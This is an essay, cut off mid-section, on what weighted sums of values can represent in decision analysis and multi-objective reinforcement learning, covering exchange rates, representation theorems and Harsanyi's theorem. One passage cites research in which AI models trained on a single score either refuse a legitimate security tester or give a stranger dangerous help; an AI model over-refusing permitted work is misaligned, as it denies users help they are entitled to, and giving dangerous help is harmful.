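# What a weighted sum of values can and cannot express: compensation, indifference and the exclusion of demoted values

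## Scores, weights and value systems

A weighted sum of values is a model of how an agent with several values chooses between options. The agent scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a fixed number, the *weight* of that value, and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. Combining a list of scores into a single number this way is called *linear scalarisation*.

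Decision analysts have long used the formula to help organisations make choices such as where to build a power station, and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) presents it to British civil servants as the standard model for weighing conflicting criteria. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use it to train agents that have several objectives at once. Anyone who uses the formula assumes that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another, that not caring about a value amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and, if weights cannot be negative, as is usual, that nobody wants less of a value for its own sake.

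Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give a recent and unusually explicit version of the model in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They aim to build software that infers from people's choices what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. They explain their definitions using a driver choosing between two routes, and the same example can illustrate most of the basic ideas.

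### From values to a ranking

A value on its own is a label, such as "efficiency" or "sustainability". It gets its meaning in a particular domain from a scoring function, which gives each option a number called the *value alignment score*. The score is higher the more the option promotes the value and lower the more it demotes it. A list of scoring functions, one per value, is a *grounding*. The same label can be grounded in different ways. "Fairness" might mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal distribution of work in another, so the same arrangement would get different scores.

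For the driver, the efficiency score is the negative of travel time and the sustainability score is the negative of fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. Route 1, a short trip through a congested city centre, scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. Route 2 follows a highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. It scores −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability.

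Neither route is better than the other on both values. Each is *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no available alternative is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A third route with scores of −2.2 and −1.5 would not be Pareto-optimal, because route 2 is better on both values. A driver who cares only about these two values could rule it out. The scores alone don't determine the choice between routes 1 and 2, which also depends on the driver.

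The driver has to supply a *value system*, an overall ranking of the options built from their scores on the separate values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require the ranking to be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Completeness allows ties but excludes *incomparability*, where an agent prefers neither option and yet doesn't regard them as equally good.

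Both conditions are necessary for representing a ranking by numbers so that the better option always gets the higher number. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the measurement of preferences, add that the two conditions are also sufficient when the set of options is finite. They stress that the numbers are far from unique, since any transformation that keeps them in the same order represents the ranking equally well. The value system is therefore the ranking itself, and the totals are one way of writing it down.

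Nothing so far mentions a weighted sum, and plenty of complete and transitive rankings have nothing to do with one. Linear scalarisation is a further and much more specific step. It sets

total = (weight 1 × score on value 1) + (weight 2 × score on value 2) + …

and ranks the options by their totals. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give their driver weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. Route 1 then comes to 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6, and route 2 to 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4. Route 2 wins, although efficiency has the larger weight and route 1 is the more efficient. A driver who gave efficiency *lexicographic priority*, ranking by efficiency alone and looking at sustainability only to break ties, would have gone through the city.

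### What a weight measures

In moving from route 1 to route 2, the driver loses 0.3 units of efficiency and gains 0.8 units of sustainability. Each unit of efficiency adds 2 to the total and each unit of sustainability adds 1, so the move takes 0.6 from the total and adds 0.8. The weights act as an exchange rate, at which this driver will give up one unit of efficiency for anything more than two units of sustainability. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, likewise defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for a lesser achievement on another.

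Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking. The driver takes the highway whether the weights are 2 and 1, 200 and 100, or ⅔ and ⅓, so many authors make weights sum to one by convention. The choice changes when the ratio passes 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. With weights of 3 and 1, route 1 totals −7.4 and route 2 totals −7.5, so the driver goes through the city.

Weights, like exchange rates, have units. Suppose the analyst records travel time in a unit half as long, so that every efficiency score doubles. Nothing about the roads or the driver has changed, but if the analyst leaves the weights at 2 and 1, route 1 now totals 2 × (−3.6) − 2.0 = −9.2 and route 2 totals 2 × (−4.2) − 1.2 = −9.6, which reverses the recommendation. To recover the driver's preference, the analyst has to halve the weight on efficiency. The table also includes another way of recording the same facts, common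 in decision analysis, which gives the worst available option on each value a score of 0 and the best a score of 100.

| How the analyst records the scores | Route 1 | Route 2 | Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | −1.8, −2.0 | −2.1, −1.2 | 2, 1 | −5.6 and −5.4 | Route 2 |
| Efficiency numbers doubled, old weights | −3.6, −2.0 | −4.2, −1.2 | 2, 1 | −9.2 and −9.6 | Route 1 |
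| Efficiency numbers doubled, weight corrected | −3.6, −2.0 | −4.2, −1.2 | 1, 1 | −5.6 and −5.4 | Route 2 |
| Worst option 0, best option 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0.43, 0.57 | 43 and 57 | Route 2 |

The first, third and last rows describe the same driver. In the first, efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, and in the third the weights are equal. In the last, sustainability has the larger weight, because each weight there is the worth of the full range from worst to best, and the two routes differ much more in fuel than in time. An analyst could therefore give any of three answers about which value matters more to this driver, depending on the scale the analyst chose.

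Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe efficiency as twice as important to their driver only relative to the stated grounding, and they caution that the result depends on the units. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), defines a grounding as a set of rankings, one for each value, with scoring functions to represent them. Two sets of scores can match those rankings perfectly and still lead to opposite choices under the same weights. Doubling the efficiency scores, for example, leaves the order of all routes by efficiency unchanged but can change which route has the highest weighted sum. A weighted sum needs differences between scores, such as the step from −2.1 to −1.8, to have a definite size, and a ranking alone doesn't provide that.

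"Importance" is therefore a poor description of a weight, though a common one. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, wrote that each weight in a linear combination quantifies the relative importance of its objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), several of whom also worked on the survey, gave a better description in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, where a weight is how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Decision analysts had reached that position decades earlier. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, used the more accurate term "scaling constants". Hobbs (1980), in *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, argued that weights must be proportional to the relative value of unit changes to reflect the trade-offs people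 will actually accept.

Asking people directly how important each criterion is can produce misleading weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guidance document, gives the example of a family buying a car. The family might give safety a very large weight because it is plainly important. But if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, the difference between the safest and the least safe matters little to the family. If the scale stretches that small difference from 0 to 100, a large weight would let it decide the purchase. The guidance instead recommends *swing weighting*, in which participants judge how much the step from the worst option to the best matters on each criterion.

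People don't make this correction unprompted. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes an experiment by Gregory Fischer in which respondents weighed salary against holidays in a job offer. Salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should have roughly doubled. When respondents simply assigned weights to the ranges, it did not increase at all, which implied that a day of holiday was worth half as much salary with the wider range as with the narrower one. Swing weighting brought the weights closer to doubling. Baron cites Keeney (1992), who calls this insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

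Comparisons of importance between agents, however, do survive a change of units. If two drivers share a grounding, and one weights efficiency and sustainability 2 to 1 while the other weights them 3 to 1, the second will give up more sustainability for a unit of efficiency, however the shared scores are rescaled. This gives Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues a good reason to assume that the people whose weights they want to compare agree at least roughly on what each value means.

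### Choices made one step at a time

A driver chooses a route one junction at a time, and each turn affects which turns are open later. The standard model for problems of this kind is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of *actions*. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. At every step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good that step was. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, and in problems with no fixed end, later rewards usually count for less. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. In the ordinary version of the problem, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes, weighted by their probability.

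In the road network, a state is the stretch of road that the car is on and an action is the choice of the next stretch. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues change one thing in the standard model: each step brings a separate reward for each value, so a stretch of road earns one number for efficiency and another for sustainability. Other authors call the result a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, and *multi-objective reinforcement learning* is the business of training agents in it. The return is now a list of numbers, one per value. Policies can be Pareto-optimal in the same sense as routes, with expected returns in place of scores, and once again the model has no single best policy until someone says how to combine the values. (Researchers in the field often call an expected return a "value", which has nothing to do with values such as sustainability.)

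Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then make three assumptions. The first is that the score of a sequence of actions on a value is the sum of the rewards for that value along the way. This works very well for travel time and fuel, but less well for other concerns. For example, if a driver minds the longest single jam and not the total delay, no sum over stretches of road can reproduce the driver's score unless the description of the state also records the jams so far.

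The second assumption is that a positive linear combination of the scores represents the agent's ranking. Together, the two assumptions let a designer replace the list of rewards at every step with one weighted reward and use any ordinary learning method, because the rewards can be added and weighted in either order. For example, let route 1 consist of two stretches with rewards of (−0.8, −0.5) and (−1.0, −1.5). Adding the rewards first gives (−1.8, −2.0), and weighting that total gives −5.6, as before. Weighting each stretch first gives −2.1 and −3.5, which also add up to −5.6. Most other ways of combining the scores lack this property, which explains much of the popularity of linear scalarisation in reinforcement learning.

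The third assumption is that agents choose by this ranking and consider anything besides their values only to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that this can reproduce the results of human deliberation closely enough for artificial agents to use, though they don't present it as a description of how people reason. They leave testing it in real situations to later work.

They concede that the second assumption is strict and limits the value systems an agent can have. In its defence they point to the driver, whose loss of efficiency on the highway is "compensated" by the gain in sustainability. *Compensation* of this kind, a higher score on one value making up for a lower score on another, is built into every sum with positive weights, whether or not people would agree to trade those values. They also write that they "do not consider agents that prefer to demote certain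 values", so their model can represent indifference to a value but not a preference for demoting it. A positive weight on efficiency can represent the driver who accepts a longer journey to save fuel, but a driver who wanted a longer journey for its own sake would need a negative weight.

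## Which preferences a weighted sum can represent

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a weighted sum represents each agent's ranking, but only some complete and transitive rankings can be represented this way. Fixed weights reproduce a ranking of all possible lists of scores, or *vectors*, including those that no real option has, if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and translation-invariant. A ranking is *continuous* if, whenever a sequence of vectors that are each at least as good as B closes in on some vector, that vector is also at least as good as B, and the same holds for "at least as bad". It is *translation-invariant* if adding the same vector to two vectors never changes how they compare.

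Translation invariance is the demanding condition. It requires an agent's preference between two options to depend only on the differences between them, not on the level from which they start. For example, a driver who prefers the highway to the city route must still prefer it when a detour at the start adds the same time and fuel to both journeys, however long the detour.

Any weighted sum meets the four conditions. Totals are numbers, so the ranking they produce can't contain a cycle, and any two totals can be compared. A small change in the scores makes a small change in the total, and adding the same amounts to both options' scores changes both totals equally. The converse also holds, and its proof is short.

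### Why the conditions are enough

Subtracting y from both sides turns a comparison of x with y into a comparison of x − y with the zero vector. The set G of vectors at least as good as zero therefore determines the whole ranking. For a driver with weights of 2 and 1, G includes (−0.3, 0.8), the change from the city route to the highway, and excludes the opposite change.

If x and y are both in G, so is x + y, because adding y to both sides of "x is at least as good as zero" makes x + y at least as good as y, which is at least as good as zero. Half of x is also in G. Otherwise zero would be strictly better than x/2, and adding x/2 to both sides would make x/2 strictly better than x, so zero would be strictly better than x, which contradicts x being in G. Repeated adding and halving shows that multiples such as 3x/8 and 5x/4 are in G, and continuity extends this to all other positive multiples.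 G is therefore a cone that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. By completeness, at least one of x and −x is in G for every x.

With two values, such a cone is a wedge with its point at zero. A wedge narrower than 180 degrees would exclude both x and −x for some x, which would violate completeness. If the wedge is wider than 180 degrees, sums of its vectors fill the plane, so the agent ranks everything equal and all the weights are zero. Otherwise G is exactly half the plane. With more values, the same reasoning gives a half-space with a flat boundary through zero. The weights are the coordinates of an arrow perpendicular to the boundary and pointing into G, and the vectors on the boundary are those whose weighted sum is zero.

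David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick published a theorem of this kind in 1954. Trockel gave a short proof of a more general version in *An alternative proof for the linear utility representation theorem* (1992).

The result fails if any one of the conditions goes:

- An agent who ranks options by their worst score violates only translation invariance. This agent ranks (4, 0) and (0, 4) equal but, after adding (0, 4) to both, prefers (4, 4) to (0, 8).
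- An agent who ranks one option at least as high as another whenever it does at least as well on two values out of three violates only transitivity. Here (2, 3, 1) beats (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) beats (2, 3, 1), and (1, 2, 3) beats (3, 1, 2).
- Lexicographic priority violates only continuity. Any gain on the first value, however tiny, outweighs a fixed loss on the second, until the gain reaches zero and the verdict flips.
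- An agent who ranks one option at least as high as another only when it is at least as good on every value violates only completeness.

These conditions overlap more than they appear to. Neuefeind and Trockel's *Continuous Linear Representability of Binary Relations* assumes translation invariance, continuity at a single point, and a condition weaker than transitivity. This weaker condition says that swapping an option for an equally good one never changes the outcome of a choice, and on its own it permits cycles. But if the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, the three conditions together yield a ranking that is complete, transitive and given by a weighted sum.

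This result does not apply to the agent in the last example, who wants superiority on every value, because Neuefeind and Trockel use a stronger form of continuity, under which any option close enough to a worse option is also worse. This agent's preferences violate that condition, since (−1, 0) is worse than (0, 0) but (−1, 0.001) is not comparable with (0, 0).

### Testing a finite list of choices

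Nobody observes a ranking of every possible vector, so an analyst usually starts with a list of choices somebody made and checks whether any weights fit all of them. For each choice, the analyst subtracts the rejected option's scores from the preferred option's scores. Weights fit the list if they give every difference vector a positive weighted sum.

*Construction of Numerical Functions*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), gives an exact test. Weights exist unless the differences can be multiplied by numbers that are zero or more, and not all zero, so that the results add up to zero on every value. Mathematicians call this a *theorem of the alternative* because either the weights or the cancelling combination must exist, but never both. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*,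 credits Scott (1964) with developing the technique for finite sets of data.

No weighted sum can represent the preferences of someone who prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Preferring (5, 5) to (10, 0) requires the second weight to be larger than the first, and preferring it to (0, 10) requires the first to be larger than the second. Negative weights don't help, because the total of (5, 5) is always the average of the other two totals, and an average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages.

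If a combination of the differences cancels, no weights can work, because weights that gave every difference a positive total would also give any positive combination of them a positive total, and the zero vector's total is always zero. To show that weights exist when no combination cancels, Krantz and colleagues draw each difference as an arrow from the origin and consider the polyhedron whose corners are the tips of the arrows. The origin then lies outside the polyhedron, and the coordinates of the polyhedron's nearest point to the origin can be used as weights. When the scores are fractions or whole numbers, the multipliers in a cancelling combination can be whole numbers. In that case, whenever no weights work, there is a list of choices, some perhaps repeated, in which the scores of everything chosen add up to exactly the scores of everything rejected. The person above chooses (5, 5)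 twice, for a sum of (10, 10), and the rejected options also add up to (10, 10).

The test in this form allows weights of any sign. Suppose a driver gives up 0.5 units of efficiency for 0.6 units of sustainability one day, but refuses to give up 0.4 for the same 0.6 another day. The differences are (−0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.6), and no positive multiples of them cancel. Some weights therefore fit both choices, but they are odd because they are negative, such as −1 and −0.75. An analyst who wants only positive weights can add (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the list, as if the driver had chosen more of each value while the other stayed the same. The two original differences plus a tenth of (1, 0) then sum to zero, so the driver fails the test.

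Passing the test can be very weak evidence for a weighted sum. Krantz and colleagues base their proof on the fact that independent equations always have a solution when there are no more equations than unknowns. With ten values, an analyst can therefore find weights that fit any ten choices whose differences are independent, whatever the person chose. The choices can provide evidence for a weighted sum only when they outnumber the values or when their differences are related, as in the (5, 5) case.

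### Linear and additive rankings

The (5, 5) preference is perfectly ordinary. People have it whenever they want some of each of two good things and care less about each further unit. To represent it, an analyst can pass a score through a curve before adding. An *additive* representation gives each value its own function and sums the results:

total = f(score on value 1) + g(score on value 2) + …

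A linear representation is the special case in which every function is a straight line. Curving just one of the functions is enough to rank (5, 5) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). If we add the square root of the first score to 0.3 times the second, (5, 5) comes to 2.24 + 1.5 = 3.74, while (10, 0) comes to 3.16 and (0, 10) to 3.00.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the classic theorem about when an additive representation exists. Vogt (1996), in *On the Order-Completion of Additive Conjoint Structures*, restates it as a result about products of ordered sets, with conditions connecting the sets. Debreu's theorem assumes less than the theorem on weights, which starts with scores and requires the ranking to respect differences between them. Debreu starts only with ordered levels on each value and a ranking of their combinations, and constructs the numbers from these. With three or more values,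 the central condition is that trade-offs among some of the values never depend on the levels of the others.

Some preferences break that condition, and no choice of curves can represent them. Suppose an adviser who cares about preventing harm and about tact has to word several warnings. When a warning can prevent only a little harm (a score of 1), the adviser prefers a tactful wording that scores 8 to a blunt one that scores 2. When it can prevent a disaster (a score of 10), the adviser doesn't care how tactful the wording is. So (1, 8) is better than (1, 2), but (10, 8) and (10, 2) are equally good. In an additive representation, the harm term is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels, leaving only the tact term, g. The first comparison then requires g(8) to be greater than g(2), while the second requires them to be equal. If the adviser thought tact was a hindrance in an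 emergency, g(8) would have to be both greater and smaller than g(2).

The rate of exchange between two values can depend on a third. A driver might spend an extra ten minutes to save a litre of fuel on a safe road but refuse on a dangerous one, where every minute adds risk. If safety is the same for both options, its term cancels when their additive totals are compared, so it can't affect the choice between minutes and litres.

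A sum can represent some preferences in which two values appear to interact. If an agent ranks options by the product of two positive scores, a unit of one score adds more when the other is high. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the scores gives the same ranking. No sum, even of rescaled scores, can represent a ranking by the worst score. That ranking treats (3, 7) and (3, 9) as equal, so 7 and 9 on the second value would have to contribute the same amount to the sum. But it also places (8, 9) above (8, 7), so they would have to contribute different amounts.

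The finite test also applies here, but the unknowns are the numbers attached to each level, such as g(2) and g(8), instead of the weights. Richer formulas are available for preferences that fail the test. Tversky's *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* gives a necessary and sufficient condition that covers any model built from sums and products of the components. One such formula for the adviser is harm prevented + tact × (10 − harm prevented) ÷ 10. It gives the two routine warnings scores of 8.2 and 2.8, and both emergency warnings a score of 10.

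An analyst could instead keep the weighted sum by moving the interaction into the scores, replacing tact with a new score, "tact where it counts", equal to tact × (10 − harm prevented) ÷ 10. Equal weights on harm prevented and the new score then reproduce the adviser's ranking. But redefining scores can make a weighted sum fit any ranking, since the analyst could use the agent's entire ranking as the score on a single value. So the claim that a weighted sum fits the agent is empty unless something besides the agent's overall choices fixes the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their companion paper, ground each value in a ranking by that value alone. This restriction would exclude the new tact score, which puts a tactful emergency warning (0) below a blunt routine one (1.8). It doesn't determine how each score is curved, though, because curving a score leaves its order unchanged.

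### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a linear formula by a different route, through choices between gambles. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was concerned with how the welfare of society depends on the welfare of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the preferences being combined may equally be one individual's competing interests. Read in that way, the theorem has three premises:

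1. The ranking by each value taken alone obeys expected utility theory.
2. The agent's overall ranking obeys it too.
3. If two prospects rank equal on every single value, they rank equal overall. This is *Pareto indifference*.

The agent's overall utility is therefore a weighted sum of the utilities for the separate values, plus a constant. Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights; determining them requires a stronger condition.

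An agent obeys expected utility theory if there are numbers, called utilities, such that the agent always ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this amounts to four axioms. Besides completeness and transitivity, there is *independence*, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the two coins are weighted, as long as they are weighted alike. The last axiom is a form of continuity: between a better and a worse outcome, some odds make the gamble exactly as good as a given outcome in the middle. (A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a fifth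 axiom about time.)

The break-even odds set the utility scale. Suppose a driver who cares only about efficiency is indifferent between a certain trip of 50 minutes and an even chance of 20 or 70 minutes. If 20 minutes has a utility of 1 and 70 minutes a utility of 0, then 50 minutes has a utility of 0.5, even though the midpoint between 20 and 70 minutes is 45.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics and works for values as well as for people. Let (a, s) be an outcome with a utility of a for efficiency and s for sustainability, each between 0 and 1, and set the overall utility of (0, 0) to zero. Compare (a, 0) for certain with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. Both have an expected utility of a for efficiency and 0 for sustainability. By Pareto indifference they are equally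 good overall, so the overall utility of (a, 0) is a times that of (1, 0). Likewise, the overall utility of (0, s) is s times that of (0, 1).

Next compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, s) or (0, 0), and the other gives (a, 0) or (0, s). The first delivers both good things together or neither, and the second always delivers exactly one of them. Considering efficiency alone, each toss offers an even chance of a or nothing, and the same goes for sustainability and s. The tosses are therefore equally good overall, and the overall utility of (a, s) must be the sum of those of (a, 0) and (0, s). Putting the steps together:

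utility of (a, s) = a × utility of (1, 0) + s × utility of (0, 1)

The weight on efficiency is the increase in overall value when efficiency moves from its worst to its best level while sustainability stays at its worst. In swing weighting, people are asked to judge this increase.

The proof assumes that any level of one value can occur with any level of the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, and that the theorem can be proved without it, though the weights may then not be unique. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that the theorem covers only a finite set of outcomes and requires Pareto indifference for every possible gamble over them. It can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes and the agent can bring about only some of the gambles.

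Pitis also compares the theorem with additive theorems in Debreu's tradition. In one of these, six axioms imply a sum that applies the same increasing function, such as a power, to every utility before adding. If both theorems allow unequal positive weights, they differ only in that function. Applying a curved function to a utility preserves its ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, but its averages no longer rank gambles correctly. The function must be a straight line if the overall utility and the separate ones are all to rank gambles by their averages.

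### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi took his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it led to utilitarianism. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out their objection. The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles. They put outcomes in the same order as a person's well-being does, but the premises don't guarantee that they measure how much better one outcome is than another for that person.

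Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with the same numbers as before. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a larger sum of utilities than one person with 10 and another with none, although the sums of well-being are equal. An evaluator who ranks outcomes by total utility therefore gives priority to the worse off, yet satisfies every premise of the theorem.

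For an agent with several values, the objection means that Harsanyi's premises support a weighted sum of utilities, but support a weighted sum of scores only when each utility is a straight-line function of its score. That condition fails for the driver who accepts a sure 50 minutes in place of an even chance of 20 or 70, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add up this driver's minutes and litres with fixed weights. A modeller who wants to add them up must also assume that the agent is neutral about risk on each score, so that a sure 5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 10.

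Harsanyi was not persuaded. According to Greaves, he argued that someone who always chose the policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities, but declined to call those utilities welfare, would be engaged in a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him better by arguing that "well-being" had no precise meaning as a quantity before decision theory, much as it is unclear whether a box "twice the size" of another has twice the side length or twice the volume. If so, Harsanyi was free to define the term precisely using gambles, and had not confused utility with another quantity that was already well defined.

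Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a related defence by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that it uses a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it inadequate as a normative argument. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists paid little attention to the debate. Those who disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

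How well Greaves's defence applies to values depends on the value. Minutes and litres are defined independently of anyone's attitude to risk, so Sen's question of whether utility tracks them has a definite answer, which for many drivers will be no. "Fairness" and "tact" have no such units, so someone has to choose a scale for them, and break-even odds are a reasonable choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one alternative, which is to measure everything in units of a single good by asking how much pleasure would make up for a given lack of achievement. That method assumes that each good contributes independently, so it can't provide evidence that they do.

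### Disputes over the premises

Suppose the scores are utilities, so that 5 is worth exactly an even chance of 0 or 10 on each value, and that someone still prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). On each value, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is as good as (5, 5) for certain, so Pareto indifference makes the toss and (5, 5) equally good overall. But by independence, a toss between two outcomes that are both worse than (5, 5) must also be worse than (5, 5). This person therefore has to give up either Pareto indifference or independence.

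Someone who cares about balance in the final outcome will give up Pareto indifference. An agent who maximises the average product of the two scores, for example, obeys all the axioms of expected utility theory. The toss has an average product of 0 and (5, 5) has a product of 25, so the agent prefers (5, 5) even though the two prospects are equal on each value. The same ranking was additive as long as every outcome was certain, since logarithms turned its products into sums. Gambles bring out the interaction. Greaves mentions the corresponding objection about people: anyone who thinks equality of well-being good in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions that apply to prospects before the uncertainty resolves. I take this to be

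 the most serious objection to the theorem as applied to values, because the wish for some balance between them is so common.

The best-known attack on independence comes from Peter Diamond (1967). In his example, one indivisible good can go to either of two people, and the two outcomes are equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for the good is exactly as good as giving it to one of them outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi's reply questioned whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Pitis gives the usual argument for the axiom, that once the coin has landed, what might have happened had it landed the other way shouldn't affect which outcome is better. Defenders can also count the unfairness of skipping the toss as part of the outcome, which removes the conflict but makes the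 axiom harder to violate and so less informative. Diamond's example has less force when applied to one agent's values, because a value such as sustainability, unlike a person, isn't treated unfairly if it never had a chance.

Harsanyi's theorem requires all the rankings to use the same probabilities, as Pitis notes, and it fails when people disagree about how likely the outcomes are. This problem doesn't arise for a single agent weighing several values, who has only one set of beliefs. But Harsanyi derives weights for one fixed set of rankings, and nothing in his premises keeps the weights the same if those rankings change. Mongin (1994) proved an analogue that covers many sets of utilities at once and offered it as a partial reply to Sen. Without a result like this, a modeller who revises what "fairness" means in a domain has no guarantee that the old weights still apply.

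## How a gain on one value pays for a loss on another

Under positive weights w₁ and w₂, a loss of d units on value 1 takes w₁ × d from the total, and a gain on value 2 adds w₂ times its size. The gain exactly makes up for the loss when the two amounts are equal, which gives

gain needed on value 2 = d × w₁/w₂

The driver's choice between the routes changes when efficiency's weight is about 2.67 times sustainability's, because the 0.8 units of sustainability gained on the highway then exactly offset the 0.3 units of efficiency lost. If the weights sum to one, the driver switches to the city once efficiency's weight exceeds 8/11, or about 73%. Someone who sees the driver take the highway therefore learns only that efficiency's weight is no more than about 73%.

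In a weighted sum, the gain needed to offset a loss depends only on the size of the loss and the two weights. Anyone who adopts this formula accepts three assumptions, each of which is hard to defend in some cases: the rate of exchange is the same at every level of the two scores, it doesn't depend on any other value, and any loss can be offset if the other score can rise far enough.

### Hard cases for a fixed rate

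Economists call two goods *perfect substitutes* when people trade them at the same rate however much they have of each, as with five-pound and ten-pound notes. Left and right shoes are the opposite extreme, since a second left shoe is worth almost nothing without a second right one. Many pairs of values lie between these extremes. If the driver has a train to catch and twenty minutes to spare, a ten-minute detour does very little harm, but another eleven minutes would mean missing the train. A weight that is the same for every minute has to overstate the harm of the early minutes or understate the harm of the last one.

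Some things are bad in excess. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of tests for AI models, uses *homeostasis* as a basic example. A body has to keep quantities such as temperature within a range, and overshooting that range harms it. If a weighted sum gives food intake a positive weight, eating more always raises the total. An analyst can fix this by scoring the distance from the target instead of the amount, but each unit of distance then counts equally, so the fourth degree of fever lowers the total no more than the first.

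If the analyst passes each score through a curve before adding, the exchange rate between the values depends on the current scores. For small changes, the worth of a unit of value 1, measured in units of value 2, is the slope of the first curve divided by the slope of the second. When both curves are logarithms, this ratio is the second score divided by the first. An agent at (5, 5) therefore trades the values one for one, while an agent at (1, 9) gives up a small amount of value 1 only in return for at least nine times as much of value 2.

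Curves don't help when the rate of exchange between usefulness and safety should depend on who is asking. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity expert who asks an AI model for code that analyses software vulnerabilities. A useful answer justifies some danger for a tester with permission to probe the system, but may justify none for a stranger. Adding the user's authorisation as a third score doesn't help, because it is the same for every draft answer and cancels out, as road safety did for the driver. The model still applies one rate to both users, so it either refuses the tester or gives the stranger dangerous help. Bao and colleagues report that training on a single score often produces one of these failures. A designer could avoid both by scoring safety as the expected harm of giving this answer to this user. But the model often doesn't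 know who the user is, so Bao and colleagues want it to ask.

The third commitment has the most disturbing consequences. Suppose that a unit of helpfulness is worth one point, a unit of safety is worth 100, and a severe violation reduces safety by 50 units, or 5,000 points. If a change to an AI model causes one such violation but also makes 60,000 conversations more helpful by 0.1 units each, the gains add up to 6,000 points, so the change raises the weighted sum by 1,000. Multiplying the weight on safety by ten only raises the number of conversations needed to outweigh the violation from just over 50,000 to just over 500,000.

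Defenders of the weighted sum can point out that people make such trades all the time. A town that builds a road knows that somebody will eventually die on it, and accepts this because the road shortens many journeys. Someone who objects to the trade at 60,000 conversations may only be objecting to the rate, in which case a larger weight on safety answers the objection. But no weights can represent the preference of someone who would refuse the trade at any number of conversations.

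### Rules that allow less compensation

Suppose a council scores five plans for a street on efficiency and sustainability, and wants to treat the two values alike. All five are Pareto-optimal. To choose between them, the council could add each plan's two scores, add their square roots, multiply the scores, or use the *minimum*, which is the lower of the two. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum is called *maximin*.

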